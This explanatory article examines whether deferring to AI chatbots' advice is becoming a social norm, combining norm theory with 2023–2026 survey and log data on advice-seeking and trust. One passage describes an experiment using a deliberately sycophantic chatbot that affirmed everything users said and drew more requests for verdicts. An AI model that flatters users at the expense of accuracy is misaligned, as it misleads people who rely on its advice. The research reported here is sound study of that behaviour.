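# Deference to AI judgment as a social norm

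## What would make deference to AI a social norm?

Deference to AI judgment means adopting an AI system's judgment in place of one's own because it is the AI's. It became possible in everyday life after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT is a chatbot that runs on a large language model, a program that learns from a vast body of text to write replies in ordinary language. Students took it up early, many of them to cheat on essays and exams. People now also ask chatbots questions they used to ask a friend, a doctor or a lawyer. Some only want advice, while others do what the chatbot recommends. Deference would become a social norm if enough people came to expect it of one another.

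### Asking, deferring and handing over

A nurse who cannot decide whether to accept a job at a hospital two hours away could consult a chatbot, defer to it or delegate the decision to it. She consults it if she asks for information and advice but keeps the judgment for herself. For example, she might ask what to look for in the contract and how people weigh a longer commute against better pay, then argue it over with her husband and make up her mind. She defers to it if she was inclined to stay, it recommended going, and she now thinks she should go for no reason she could give except that the chatbot's answer was yes. She delegates if she lets its recommendation settle a consequential decision like this one with little checking or deliberation, for example by pasting in the offer letter, reading the word "accept" and signing the same evening without checking the salary or thinking about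 the commute.

Deference and delegation often go together, but either can occur without the other. A nurse may defer to a chatbot on the next pension sum because she has checked its arithmetic many times and always found it right. Someone with two equally good offers may let a chatbot pick, as she might toss a coin, without thinking it knows better.

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, draw the line in a similar place. In their definition, a person delegates when they use an AI system's recommendation, interpretation or framing in a consequential decision with little independent verification, little comparison with alternatives, or "reduced deliberative engagement". Any one of these is enough, so the definition would include the nurse who verifies every figure but never thinks of asking a third hospital. It might also include a nurse who makes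 her own decision but accepts the chatbot's framing of it as a choice between career and family.

Their paper argues for a research programme and reports no new data, and it is inconsistent about how common delegation is. They write that when a user asks a language model to evaluate a job offer, the output in many cases replaces the user's own reasoning. A few lines later they say that the evidence is too thin to tell how widespread this is, which is the safer claim. Existing studies, they warn, "do not yet establish widespread delegation" in the strong sense, because most measure intentions, willingness, adoption or self-reported use, and few observe anyone relying on AI in a decision that matters.

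They also propose finding out by observing what people do when an AI recommendation conflicts with their earlier view, an expert's advice or an alternative placed in front of them. Researchers would record how long people spend on the options, whether they look for a second opinion, and whether they can justify the decision in their own words. By that standard, the nurse who changed her mind is much more informative than a nurse who already wanted the job and found that the chatbot agreed.

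### What Altman said

Two remarks that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made in 2025 show how easily asking AI for advice can be confused with obeying it. He made the earlier one at an event held by the venture-capital firm Sequoia, where an audience member asked about surprising uses of ChatGPT among young people. Altman answered that they "don't really make life decisions" without asking ChatGPT what they should do. The remark appears in Sequoia Capital's transcript, *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’* (2025), and Fortune (2025) reported it on 13 May. Altman added, in what he called a "gross oversimplification", that older people use ChatGPT as a replacement for Google, people in their twenties and thirties use it as a life adviser, and students use it as an operating system. Read literally, his remark about life decisions means that young people consult ChatGPT,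 but not necessarily that they follow its advice.

Altman went further on 22 July, when a questioner at a conference on bank capital asked what kept him up at night. The Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025) records his answer. He described young people who feel unable to make any decision without telling ChatGPT everything, and who say "I'm going to do whatever it says." He called this "a really common thing with young people" and said that OpenAI was studying it. He added that even if the advice were better than any human therapist's, something about collectively deciding to live as the AI tells us feels "bad and dangerous".

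Altman did make both statements, and the second does describe deference. But they are weak evidence of how many people defer, because he gave no figure on either occasion. OpenAI can see much of how people use its product, so "really common" may be based on data, but it may just as easily be based on anecdotes he heard.

Altman himself is a more useful example from the same conversation. He said that he would probably enter his own symptoms and test results into ChatGPT, and that it is a better diagnostician than most doctors in the world, but that he really did not want to entrust his medical fate to it with no human doctor involved. Using an AI system, trusting it, following it and being expected to follow it are separate things, and evidence for one does not establish the others.

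The worry about deference applies even when AI gives good advice. Altman imagined a president who cannot improve on a future model's recommendation and cannot understand it either. He said that handing the decision to the model might be right in each single case, but society would still have moved a large part of its decision-making to a system it does not fully understand. This is close to what other writers call gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in their institutions. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno add that people who all consult similar systems may end up deciding alike, lose the capacity to deliberate for themselves, and absorb values that a few developers built in. They grant that AI advice can also improve poor decisions and reach people who cannot afford a professional.

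### What a social norm is

Altman's word "collectively" needs explaining, because millions of people could each defer to a chatbot for private reasons without any norm among them. In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gives an influential account of what a norm requires. She holds that a social norm exists only if enough people believe that it exists and applies to a given type of situation, and only if they prefer to follow it when certain conditions are met. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) sets out these conditions. A person must have an empirical expectation, the belief that a large enough part of her group follows the rule in that type of situation. She must also have a normative expectation, the belief that a large enough part of the group expects her to follow it. In some cases, she also believes that they may punish her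 if she does not. How many people are "enough" varies from person to person.

A social norm is a rule people follow because they believe others follow it and think people should. For the nurse, the rule might be to ask the AI before a big decision and do what it recommends. She is following a norm if she prefers to comply because her friends and family do and think she should, but would feel free to ignore the rule if she learned that they didn't.

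That last clause separates norms from habits. Bicchieri's *Diagnosing Norms*, the opening chapter of her book *Norms in the Wild*, gives the example of umbrellas, which people put up when it rains whatever their neighbours do. Even if a whole town does this, it is a shared custom rather than a norm. If the nurse asks a chatbot because it is free, quick and available at midnight, and would keep asking if nobody else did, she has a habit, and ten million people like her have a custom.

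Fashions depend only on what other people do. Someone who tries a chatbot because all her friends have one wants to be like them, and she need not think that anyone would blame her for abstaining. An employer's rule falls short of a social norm for a different reason. Staff who run every report through an AI tool because the handbook requires it, and who fear a formal warning, would comply even if they thought that no colleague did. Formal rules and social norms can exist side by side. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, observes that contracts formally regulate the relation between employer and employee, but reputation and other informal pressures usually influence it more.

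Practices are rarely purely customs or purely norms. A custom can become a norm, and the same practice can be a custom for some people and a norm for others. A review of Bicchieri's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of hand-washing. Some people wash to protect themselves and would do so alone on an island, while others, perhaps already ill, wash because they think people expect it of them. People could easily have a similar mix of reasons for asking an AI before deciding.

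The difference matters because a habit lasts only as long as it suits the person who has it, whereas a norm can hold people who would all prefer to be rid of it. Bicchieri demonstrates this with the codes that demand honour killings. Suppose everyone else in the group acts alike, and rank the four possible outcomes for a single member:

| | Everyone else follows the rule | Everyone else has dropped it |
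|---|---|---|
| This person follows it | second best | third best |
| This person does not | worst | best |

Each member does better to follow the rule if everyone else follows it, because conforming is their second-best outcome and dissenting alone is their worst, and to drop it if everyone else has dropped it. Both states are therefore stable, and the group can stay in the one that every member likes less. It stays there because a lone dissenter meets ridicule and exclusion (the bottom left cell). A norm of deference to AI could be stable in the same way, even if everyone would rather decide for themselves, provided that doing so carried a similar penalty.

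### What people do and what they approve of

Psychologists call the two kinds of expectation descriptive and injunctive norms. *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren 1990), a study of littering, distinguished descriptive norms, which concern what others do, from injunctive norms, which concern what most others approve or disapprove of. Both are matters of perception. A descriptive norm, for example, is what people believe others in their group do, and that belief can be wrong. (Bicchieri uses "descriptive norm" more narrowly, for fashions and similar patterns that people copy from one another.) Cialdini and colleagues stressed that the two kinds of norm can conflict in one situation. In an office, for example, everybody might assume that the others use AI and also that they look down on it.

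*Would I regret being different?* (Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes, 2025) applied the distinction to AI. Online participants in the United Kingdom imagined being a new employee at a consulting firm who has to write a market analysis. Depending on the version, the employee sees that either colleagues or the manager usually turn to either an AI tool or a senior analyst. The employee then chooses the AI or the analyst, and the client dislikes the report. Participants rated how much they would regret the choice. They reported more regret for going against the office pattern than for following it, and more for choosing the AI than for choosing the analyst. The extra regret over AI was smaller when AI was the usual choice. Whether the pattern came from colleagues or the manager made no significant difference.

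The experiment supports the idea that people find a failure easier to bear when they did what everyone does, but it does not establish a social norm. Participants read a story that described what others in the office usually did but did not mention what anyone approved of. The story also fixed the employee's choice, so the ratings measure imagined regret after a bad result and do not show whether the office pattern would have changed anyone's decision.

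### Four tests

Bicchieri's conditions, together with the part that blame plays in holding a norm in place, yield four things to look for in the evidence on AI:

1. Many people do it.
2. People believe that many others do it.
3. People think that one ought to do it, and believe that others think so too.
4. Those who do not do it face criticism, or have to explain themselves.

Usage logs and surveys can show that many people defer to AI. This is by far the easiest evidence to collect, but it is the least informative, because a count of users cannot distinguish a norm from a mere habit, such as Bicchieri's example of tooth-brushing. A norm is also not always visible in what people do. Bicchieri recounts the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's study of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and create a debt. Hardly anyone was seen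 returning favours, yet only a norm of returning favours explains why they worked at night. Similarly, a man who never uses a chatbot but avoids telling his friends how he reached a decision may be better evidence of a norm than a heavy user.

Surveys need to ask separately what people believe others think, because people misjudge one another. In the early 1970s, a researcher asked landlords in Oregon whether they would rent to an unmarried couple. All of them said yes, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would. A survey that asks people only whether they themselves approve of following AI advice would miss a gap like that. Theorists disagree about whether people's own attitudes or their beliefs about others' attitudes matter more. Bicchieri argues that a norm gets its force from what people believe others think. The philosophers Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin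 and Nicholas Southwood require that a significant share of the group hold the attitude themselves and that a significant share know this. If most people privately thought deference foolish but supposed that everyone else expected it, deference would be a norm on Bicchieri's account but not on that of Brennan and colleagues.

Criticism of people who deviate is the sign of a norm that researchers can most easily overhear. Bicchieri says a norm can exist without punishment, and that punishment, where it exists, ranges from gossip to ostracism. Brennan and colleagues consider accountability central to norms, which entitle people to praise and blame each other. Blame may start mildly. In McDonald and Crandall's (2015) account, the group first talks to the person who deviates to bring her round, and takes away status or excludes her only if that fails and the norm is important. If the nurse turned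 down the job and regretted it, an example of the early stage would be her brother asking whether she had even checked with ChatGPT.

His question would be evidence only of a norm of consulting AI. Her family might expect her to ask a chatbot and still think her foolish for simply obeying it, so the four tests have to be applied separately to asking and to following. They also have to be applied separately to each group and type of decision, since people who expect one another to ask about a symptom may not expect the same for a marriage. Although Altman's remarks focused on the young, he described only how many people ask and how many obey. He did not say whether a twenty-year-old who made up her own mind would have to justify that to her friends.

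## How often do people ask AI what to do, and has it grown since 2023?

About half of American adults now use an AI chatbot, up from a third in 2024. Only roughly one adult in ten asks one for advice about their personal life, according to two surveys from 2026, and there is much less evidence on how fast that group is growing.

### How many people use chatbots

According to the polling organisation Pew Research Center (2026), the share of American adults who had used ChatGPT rose from 18% in July 2023 to 23% in early 2024, 34% in early 2025 and 44% in February 2026. The share who had used any chatbot rose from 33% in August 2024 to 49% in February 2026, when Pew surveyed 5,119 people.

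Until 2025, Pew asked "Have you ever used" the product, and asked only people who had heard at least a little about it. In 2026 it asked everyone "Do you ever use" a chatbot. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and never went back would have said yes to the old question and should say no to the new one. The new wording therefore probably lowered the 2026 figure, and the real growth may be larger than sixteen points. Asking everyone could have raised the figure, but not by much, since few people who had heard nothing about chatbots would knowingly use one.

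About a quarter of adults use a chatbot every day, including 4% who say they use one almost constantly. *Americans and AI 2026*, Pew's report on the survey (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that 57% of adults under 50 use ChatGPT, compared with 28% of older adults. Two-thirds of people who don't use chatbots think they are unlikely to start within a year. But six in ten adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, so at least one adult in ten reads these without ever using a chatbot.

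Use in the United Kingdom also seems to have risen quickly. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) cites a 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, in which 40% of the public had used a large language model, and a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC, in which 58% had and 35% did so every week. Some of the gap may come from differences in sampling and questions. Results can differ widely between surveys. In Enock and Margetts's own survey of 2,002 adults, from December 2025, 93% had used a language model. They matched their sample to the population by age, gender and region, but recruited it through Prolific, a website whose members take part in studies for pay, and 89% of respondents rated their digital skills as good or very good.

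### How many ask for advice

Most of this use has little to do with decisions. In Pew's 2026 survey, 42% of American adults used chatbots to search for information. Gottfried and colleagues note that this is also a top use among teenagers. One in five adults had sought medical advice from a chatbot, and the same share had asked about diet or fitness. One in ten used a chatbot for emotional support or advice.

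*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, gives a higher figure, but it covers more than advice. The survey, which YouGov conducted in May, found that 27% of American adults who use the internet had turned to AI for social, emotional or personal purposes in the previous six months. This group includes anyone who chose at least one of seven purposes, and the most common, chosen by two-thirds of them, was entertainment. Only 38% of the group had asked for advice on personal matters such as relationships, friendships or life choices. That is about 10% of adults online, close to Pew's figure for emotional support or advice.

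The Elon researchers also asked this group which big decisions and questions they had explored with AI. The answers included career or education (39%), major family issues (31%), legal matters (30%), spiritual or philosophical beliefs (26%), and how to vote (11%). People also asked about their health, investments, and large purchases. The results depend heavily on how the question is phrased. In this group, 38% had sought advice on personal matters, but 53% agreed that they turn to AI for advice on difficult situations with others, and 29% said they had used it to talk about problems in their personal relationships.

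Younger adults use AI more for such things, but the gap opens at around age 50, later than Altman suggested when he singled out the young. In the Elon survey, 36% of adults under 30 and 38% of those aged 30 to 49 were in the group, compared with 17% of those aged 50 to 64.

In Britain, Enock and Margetts asked people who use language models at least weekly how often they use them for personal and emotional support, such as talking through relationship problems or getting help with important decisions. 12% said very often and 19% said occasionally, a total of 31%, while 45% said never. Women and younger people were more likely to use AI this way. If the 31% also holds for the weekly users in the Ipsos survey, about 11% of British adults use AI this way at least occasionally.

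The share is higher among heavy users. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes an experiment on AI advisers with 121 participants, 87% of whom used chatbots at least a few times a week. Even so, fewer than half (45%) asked a chatbot about personal decisions or dilemmas that often, and 12% never did. The group was small and far from typical.

### What the companies' logs count

AI companies can count users' messages instead of relying on users' memories. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, a summary of the company's 2025 study, puts 49% of messages in a category called "Asking". *ChatGPT really does offer mundane utility*, a blog post by one of the study's authors, explains that this category covers both requests for information and requests for help with a decision. It would include a question about the capital of Peru as well as one about whether to divorce, so it is too broad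 to support OpenAI's interpretation that people value ChatGPT most as an adviser. The post also reports that "Asking" had grown to 52% of messages by July 2025. A year earlier, it had been level with "Doing", which means having ChatGPT produce something such as text or code.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used a much narrower definition. Researchers at the company drew a million conversations with its chatbot, Claude, from March and April 2026 and kept only those from unique users, about 639,000. A Claude model then picked out the conversations in which people asked what they specifically should do in their personal lives, excluding requests for facts or general opinions. About 6% qualified, or some 38,000 conversations.

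Health and wellness made up 27% of these conversations, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. The rest concerned personal development, law, parenting, ethics and spirituality. Questions about relationships, which dominate public discussion of the subject, were therefore less than 1% of all conversations. In 22% of cases, people mentioned that they had also sought help from other sources, such as family, friends or professionals. Anthropic concedes that it cannot tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind.

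In spring 2026, Anthropic gave three outside research groups summary results from about 250,000 conversations each, without showing them the conversations themselves (*Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, 2026). At Stanford, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a model rate the stakes of each task in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*. It rated 56% of tasks as at least "consequential", meaning they affected outsiders, were hard to undo or carried a high cost. That is about 37% of all conversations, because 34% of conversations involved no task to rate. Anthropic's summary overstated the result as over half of Claude conversations.

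Many of these tasks were work, such as drafting a contract, and few were personal decisions. The rating also depends on effects on other people, which may be why personal health and lifestyle guidance ranked eighth of nine areas, below creative writing. In 72% of conversations, the user led and Claude assisted. People copied Claude's output unchanged in 21% of the least serious conversations and 13% of the most serious, which suggests they take more care when more is at stake.

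The accuracy of these ratings depends on the model that made them. Shao and colleagues refined each question until the model's labels matched their own, but they used only ten public conversations per question. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that a model required to judge every conversation will do so even when it has little evidence.

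### Asking for a verdict

"Should I take the job?" and "What should I consider before taking the job?" are both requests for guidance, but only the first asks the chatbot to decide. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, set out to count the two separately. They call it oracle use when someone asks a language model for a verdict, decision or script on a subjective personal question. They distinguish four oracle roles and pair each with a role in which the model helps users to judge for themselves. The nurse with the distant job offer might ask:

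| What she wants | Oracle role | Non-oracle role |
|---|---|---|
| To understand herself or someone else | Interpreter: "Is my boss hurt that I applied elsewhere?" | Contextualizer: "What might explain my boss's short reply?" |
| A judgment of right and wrong | Evaluator: "Is it selfish to make my husband move?" | Deliberator: "How might different people see this?" |
| To choose what to do | Decision-maker: "Should I take the job?" | Strategist: "What are my options, and where could each lead?" |
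| To write something | Ghost-writer: "Write my resignation letter." | Editor: "Here is my letter. Make it warmer." |

People can use AI as an oracle without deferring to it. Cheng and colleagues classify requests by their wording, and they acknowledge that they do not know what people did with the answers. A nurse who types "Should I take the job?" and then argues with the reply is only consulting the chatbot, but she counts as an oracle user, as does a student who has a chatbot write an email asking for an extension.

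They first applied the scheme to about 68,000 public prompts (the messages people send to a model). Most came from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from February 2023 to May 2024. The other 8,526 prompts and responses came from ThoughtTrace, which researchers collected from 1,058 people in 2026. A language model sorted the prompts, and it agreed with two human experts about as well as they agreed with each other. When people wanted to understand someone or to judge right and wrong, more than 90% of their requests were oracle requests. When they wanted to choose what to do, only about 45% were, so they asked for options slightly more often than for a decision.

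The paper describes oracle use in these prompts as rising from 2023 to 2026, but the public data support a narrower claim. ThoughtTrace is a single snapshot, so the evidence for a trend comes only from WildChat, which covers sixteen months. Among personal questions in WildChat, the shares for interpreter and evaluator rose over time (a correlation of 0.55 for each) and the share for strategist fell (−0.72). These correlations measure how steadily the shares changed, not how much. As a share of all prompts, including impersonal ones, only the increase in interpreting was statistically significant.

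The evidence that runs to 2026 comes from 52 Americans who donated their ChatGPT or Claude histories, which contain 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. The share of oracle requests rose more steadily in these histories, with a correlation of 0.80. Cheng and colleagues estimated that, over the last two years, the odds that a donor asked the AI to decide something in messages about work and learning grew by 35% a year, and the odds that a donor asked it to judge something grew by 49%. In messages about relationships, the odds of a request for a judgment grew by 31% a year, but the odds of a request for a decision did not change significantly. Ghost-writing became less common in both areas.

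This is the best available evidence that people increasingly ask AI for verdicts, but it comes from very few people, and only those who regularly used a chatbot for personal matters could take part. Of 932 people who began the screening survey, 139 qualified and 52 finished. Cheng and colleagues also note that they cannot fully separate changes in how people behave from changes in the models and in who uses them.

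### What the donors thought they were doing

Before seeing an analysis of their histories, the donors ranked the ways they used AI. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent use. For the group as a whole, the most frequent use was having AI decide what they should do, but they ranked it fourth. They ranked getting more information to make a judgment second, when it was second to last.

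Part of this gap may come from donors and researchers labelling the same request differently. A donor who types "Should I go?" and treats the reply as one opinion among several could honestly describe that as gathering information, but Cheng and colleagues would count it as asking for a decision. Still, all but one of the donors accepted the analysis as accurate, and 35 expressed surprise. One had not realised how often they relied on AI "to tell me what to think or do". Twenty-three said they used AI more than they would like, 25 said about the right amount and 4 said too little. When asked what they would change, 19 said they would rely on it less for verdicts.

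### What leads people to ask for verdicts

Cheng and colleagues tested in an experiment whether people ask more of a machine than of a person. Their 520 participants each discussed a real work or relationship decision they were unsure about. Some knew they were talking to an AI, while the others talked to an AI posing as another participant. Oracle requests made up 20% of messages from people who knew they were talking to an AI and 11% from those who believed they were talking to a person. Most of the difference came from people asking the AI to decide for them.

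The result fits the idea that people treat AI as an authority, but an AI pretending to be a stranger also writes differently from an AI assistant, and its style may have discouraged such questions. Within the AI group, people who had earlier described AI in warmer terms were more likely to ask for a verdict. This correlation may exist because people who already rely on AI come to think of it warmly.

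In the second study, Cheng and colleagues reanalysed 95,405 messages from an earlier three-week experiment in which 1,015 Americans talked to one of three versions of a chatbot. One affirmed whatever they said, one contradicted them, and a balanced version did neither. The affirming version was an extreme case of sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Oracle requests were about equally common with the affirming version (5.4%) and the contradicting one (5.5%), and less common with the balanced one (4.4%). Over the three weeks, these requests increased significantly only among people with the affirming chatbot, who increasingly asked it to interpret themselves and others.

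A difference of one percentage point is small, but because people were randomly assigned a chatbot, it is good evidence that a chatbot's manner affects what people ask of it. Developers may also have a reason to keep chatbots opinionated. Cheng and colleagues trained several models to give fewer verdicts and showed the results to 200 people, who preferred the original replies even though they thought the new ones would better help them develop their own interpretation.

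### Why surveys and logs disagree

Pew found that 10% of American adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 20% for medical advice, while Anthropic found that 6% of conversations sought personal guidance. These figures can all be right, because the survey percentages are shares of people, while percentages from logs are shares of conversations or messages. If a woman has fifty conversations with a chatbot in a month and asks what to do about her mother in three of them, a survey would count her as someone who seeks advice, even though only 6% of her conversations ask for it.

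In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) surveyed 300 people who also donated their ChatGPT histories. In the survey, 67% said they used ChatGPT for daily life and decision support, and 45% said they used it for medical advice. Health was the most common topic in the histories, but it accounted for only about 10% of conversations.

Faulty memory and embarrassment also make self-reports less reliable. Karnam and colleagues point out that people tend to under-report AI use when they think it looks bad, and Cheng's donors misjudged even what they were willing to admit. Public posts can distort the picture in the other direction, because people choose what to write about. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on the risks of relying on AI, cites a ranking of AI uses in which therapy and companionship came first in 2025. That ranking was based mainly on anonymous Reddit posts, and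 people are probably more likely to post about a chatbot that helped them through a divorce than about one that tidied up an email.

Logs have weaknesses too. Each covers one company's customers, and in Pew's survey only 6% of American adults used Claude. WildChat's users knew that researchers would read their conversations, which may have changed how they behaved. Outsiders can rarely check how companies categorise conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of 202,590 donated conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, criticises companies for releasing only summary statistics, which others cannot re-analyse. Its donors were people who do paid online work, two-thirds of them men, so the study does not establish how common advice-seeking is in those countries.

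### Growing use and the four tests

The first of the four tests for a norm was whether many people do it. In the United States, using a chatbot now meets that test, at least among adults under 50. Asking a chatbot for personal advice may meet it among heavy users, but not yet among adults as a whole. These figures don't measure how many people follow the advice.

Growth alone cannot meet the other three tests, because use would rise in the same way if every new user had started for private reasons. Cheng's donors gave mostly private reasons for taking personal questions to AI: 81% said it was available when they needed it, 65% said it was faster or easier than asking a person, and 58% said it felt less judgmental. Someone could have all three reasons without knowing anyone else who used a chatbot, so these reasons suggest a habit in Bicchieri's sense.

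A habit can still spread until people notice it in one another and begin to expect it. To find out whether this has happened, a survey would have to ask people how many of their friends consult AI before a big decision, and what they would think of a friend who did not. Two of the 52 donors described feeling that they had no choice. One said that asking AI to help them work things out for themselves had "never felt like an option", and could not say why. The other wanted to use AI less but called it "kind of unavoidable" at work. That might reflect colleagues' expectations, but it could equally reflect an employer's rule or a heavy workload.

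## How far do people say they trust AI advice?

In a British survey from December 2025, about two-thirds of adults said they at least somewhat trust what chatbots tell them about health, law and elections, but only 38% said the same about personal relationships. Opinions of AI in general are more negative, especially in richer countries. Between 2022 and 2024, people in many countries became less willing to rely on AI, even as more of them used it.

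### Trust by topic

Enock and Margetts asked their 2,002 respondents how much they trusted the accuracy of information from six sources. Each person rated the sources on two randomly assigned topics. The table shows the percentage who trusted each source "somewhat" or "very much".

| Topic | Experts | Online search | Friends and family | Chatbots | Newspapers and TV | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
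| Public services | 88 | 90 | 87 | 71 | 57 | 32 |
| Climate change | 91 | 81 | 66 | 70 | 60 | 28 |
| Legal matters | 97 | 85 | 76 | 69 | 42 | 18 |
| Health | 97 | 82 | 80 | 67 | 42 | 19 |
| Elections | 87 | 79 | 80 | 63 | 56 | 27 |
| Personal relationships | 78 | 48 | 90 | 38 | 30 | 18 |

Chatbots ranked below experts and online search in trust on every topic, and below friends and family on every topic except climate change. Most of the trust in them was mild. Only 18% of people trusted chatbots "very much" on health, and 10% on relationships.

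Trust in chatbots was 29 points lower on relationships than on health, but trust in online search was 34 points lower, so the low figure for relationships may not reflect a particular distrust of chatbots. People may doubt that any source that doesn't know them can advise them about their marriage. If so, trust could rise as chatbots store more about their users. "Accuracy" is also an odd standard for this topic, since whether to leave a husband is not a question of fact. Someone who trusts a chatbot's information on relationships may still not follow its advice about her own.

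These figures probably overstate trust among British adults as a whole, because the sample included so many frequent chatbot users. About 68% used a chatbot at least weekly, compared with 35% in the Ipsos survey for the BBC. On every topic, the odds of trusting a chatbot were between 3.3 and 4.5 times as high for weekly users as for other people. If only 35% of the sample had been weekly users, the share trusting chatbots on health would have been roughly 56% instead of 67%. The online panel also had a high share of graduates (59%), but this probably matters less, because Enock and Margetts report no link between education and trust.

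### Doubts about AI in general

Gottfried and colleagues found that 40% of American adults expect AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, while 16% expect a positive one and 31% expect equal amounts of good and harm. Adults under 30 are the most pessimistic (48% negative, 14% positive), although they are also the most likely to use chatbots (66%). More of them expect AI to harm them personally (37%) than to benefit them (20%). The young people Altman described as consulting ChatGPT on every decision are in this age group.

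Groups that use AI heavily are not always pessimistic about it. Asian Americans use chatbots more than the other ethnic groups in Pew's survey, and they are the only group in which more people expect AI to benefit them (41%) than to harm them (20%).

These questions are about AI's effects over two decades, so the answers are weak evidence of whether people believe what a chatbot tells them today. A student who expects AI to take the job she is training for may still trust its advice about a rash. Worries about work do seem to be a large part of the unease. For *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), the communications firm Edelman polled about 1,000 people in each of Brazil, China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Introducing the poll in Fortune, the firm's chief executive, Richard Edelman (2025), described "a deep sense of unease about the employment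 effects" of AI and a poor understanding of what ordinary consumers gain from it.

People also have different things in mind when they answer questions about "AI". Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), which lists all the questions and results from the survey Gottfried and colleagues describe, includes a question about the first type of AI that comes to mind. Chatbots were the most common answer, at only 29%. Another 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, and 7% images and videos.

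When Pew asked chatbot users about chatbots, the answers were much more favourable. 58% said chatbots help how informed they are, and 10% said they hurt it. Only 13% said chatbots help their relationships with other people, while 15% said they hurt them and most saw no effect. The question was about effects rather than trust, but as in the British result, people valued chatbots more for information than for their personal lives. People who don't use chatbots are more doubtful, and 45% of them gave distrust of chatbots' accuracy as a major reason for not using them.

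Some surveys of "AI trust" measure something other than trust in AI's answers. Morning Consult's *The AI Trust Report* (2026) mainly measures whether people trust AI brands "to do the right thing". A man could believe a chatbot's explanation of his blood test and still not trust its maker to keep the result private.

### Has trust risen or fallen?

The best evidence of change over time comes from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a University of Melbourne study with funding from the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. The researchers surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. For 17 of those countries, they could compare the answers with a survey from late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Pew has a shorter series for the United States on confidence in institutions.

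| What people said | Where | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing to rely on AI systems | 17 countries | 52% (2022) | 43% (2024) |
| AI systems are trustworthy | 17 countries | 63% (2022) | 56% (2024) |
| Worried about AI systems | 17 countries | 49% (2022) | 62% (2024) |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | United States | 59% (2024) | 59% (2026) |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | United States | 62% (2024) | 67% (2026) |

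Reliance, in the first row, comes closest to deference, because Gillespie and colleagues define it as willingness to depend on an AI system's output, such as a recommendation or a decision. Reliance fell in 12 of the 17 countries, including Japan, from 43% to 21%, and Brazil, from 67% to 53%. Over the same two years, the share of employees in these countries who used AI at work rose from 54% to 67%.

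Gillespie and colleagues think people became more cautious as they used AI more and met its mistakes. This is plausible, since 54% of people across the 47 countries said they had experienced or observed inaccurate results from AI, but the researchers did not test it. The fall may also come from a change in what people had in mind when asked about AI. Someone who said in 2022 that she would rely on AI may have been thinking of her satnav, while in 2024 she was more likely to be thinking of a chatbot that had invented a court case. Her answer could have changed even if she had not lost trust in anything.

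Evidence from after 2024 is mostly about trust in companies and governments. Americans' confidence in AI companies did not change between 2024 and 2026, although chatbot use rose a great deal. Their confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI fell slightly overall, but the two parties moved in opposite directions. The share of Republicans without confidence fell from 70% to 61%, while the share of Democrats rose by 20 points to 74%. Since the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys, the answers probably reflect opinions of the administration as much as of AI. Worldwide, trust in technology companies fell by three points going into 2026, though it rose in a few countries, including China, according to *Trust in tech companies dropped globally* (Jones, 2026), a report on Edelman's annual survey.

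The polling company Ipsos has run a yearly survey of attitudes to AI since 2022, but its worldwide averages are hard to compare across years because, as Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes, the countries taking part have changed. Attitudes differ far more between countries than they change within most countries over two years. Gillespie and colleagues found that 79% of people in Nigeria were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 25% in Finland. The average was 57% in emerging economies and 39% in advanced ones. Adding a few emerging economies to a survey could therefore raise the average level of trust even if nobody had changed their mind.

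None of these trends measures trust in a chatbot's answers. Enock and Margetts measured it only once, and they offer their results as a baseline for later surveys.

### How use can grow without trust

At any one time, people who trust AI more also use it more. Gillespie and colleagues found a correlation of 0.48 between the two, and the British results point the same way. Over time, however, use has risen while trust has fallen or stayed flat. Trust helps to explain who uses AI most, but cost and convenience can increase use among everyone, including people with doubts.

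Many people use AI without trusting it. Across the 47 countries, 66% used it at least every few months, but only 46% were willing to trust it, so at least a fifth of the population must have used it without being willing to trust it. In Pew's survey, a quarter of American chatbot users said they enjoy using chatbots "not too much" or not at all.

Convenience is probably the main reason. Enock and Margetts suggest that people may choose a source that is easy to reach and "trusted enough" over one they trust more but can't easily reach. A father whose child has a fever at two in the morning may trust his doctor far more than a chatbot, but the surgery is shut. Most of the people who donated their chat histories to Cheng and colleagues said they took personal questions to AI because it was available or quick. If convenience is the main reason, people need only a minimum level of trust to use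 AI, and use can keep growing after that even if trust doesn't.

Some people have no better source of advice than AI. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that AI may seem more beneficial in emerging economies because it fills gaps there, such as a shortage of doctors. But people in those countries also trust AI more, so a lack of alternatives alone cannot explain why use has grown where trust is low.

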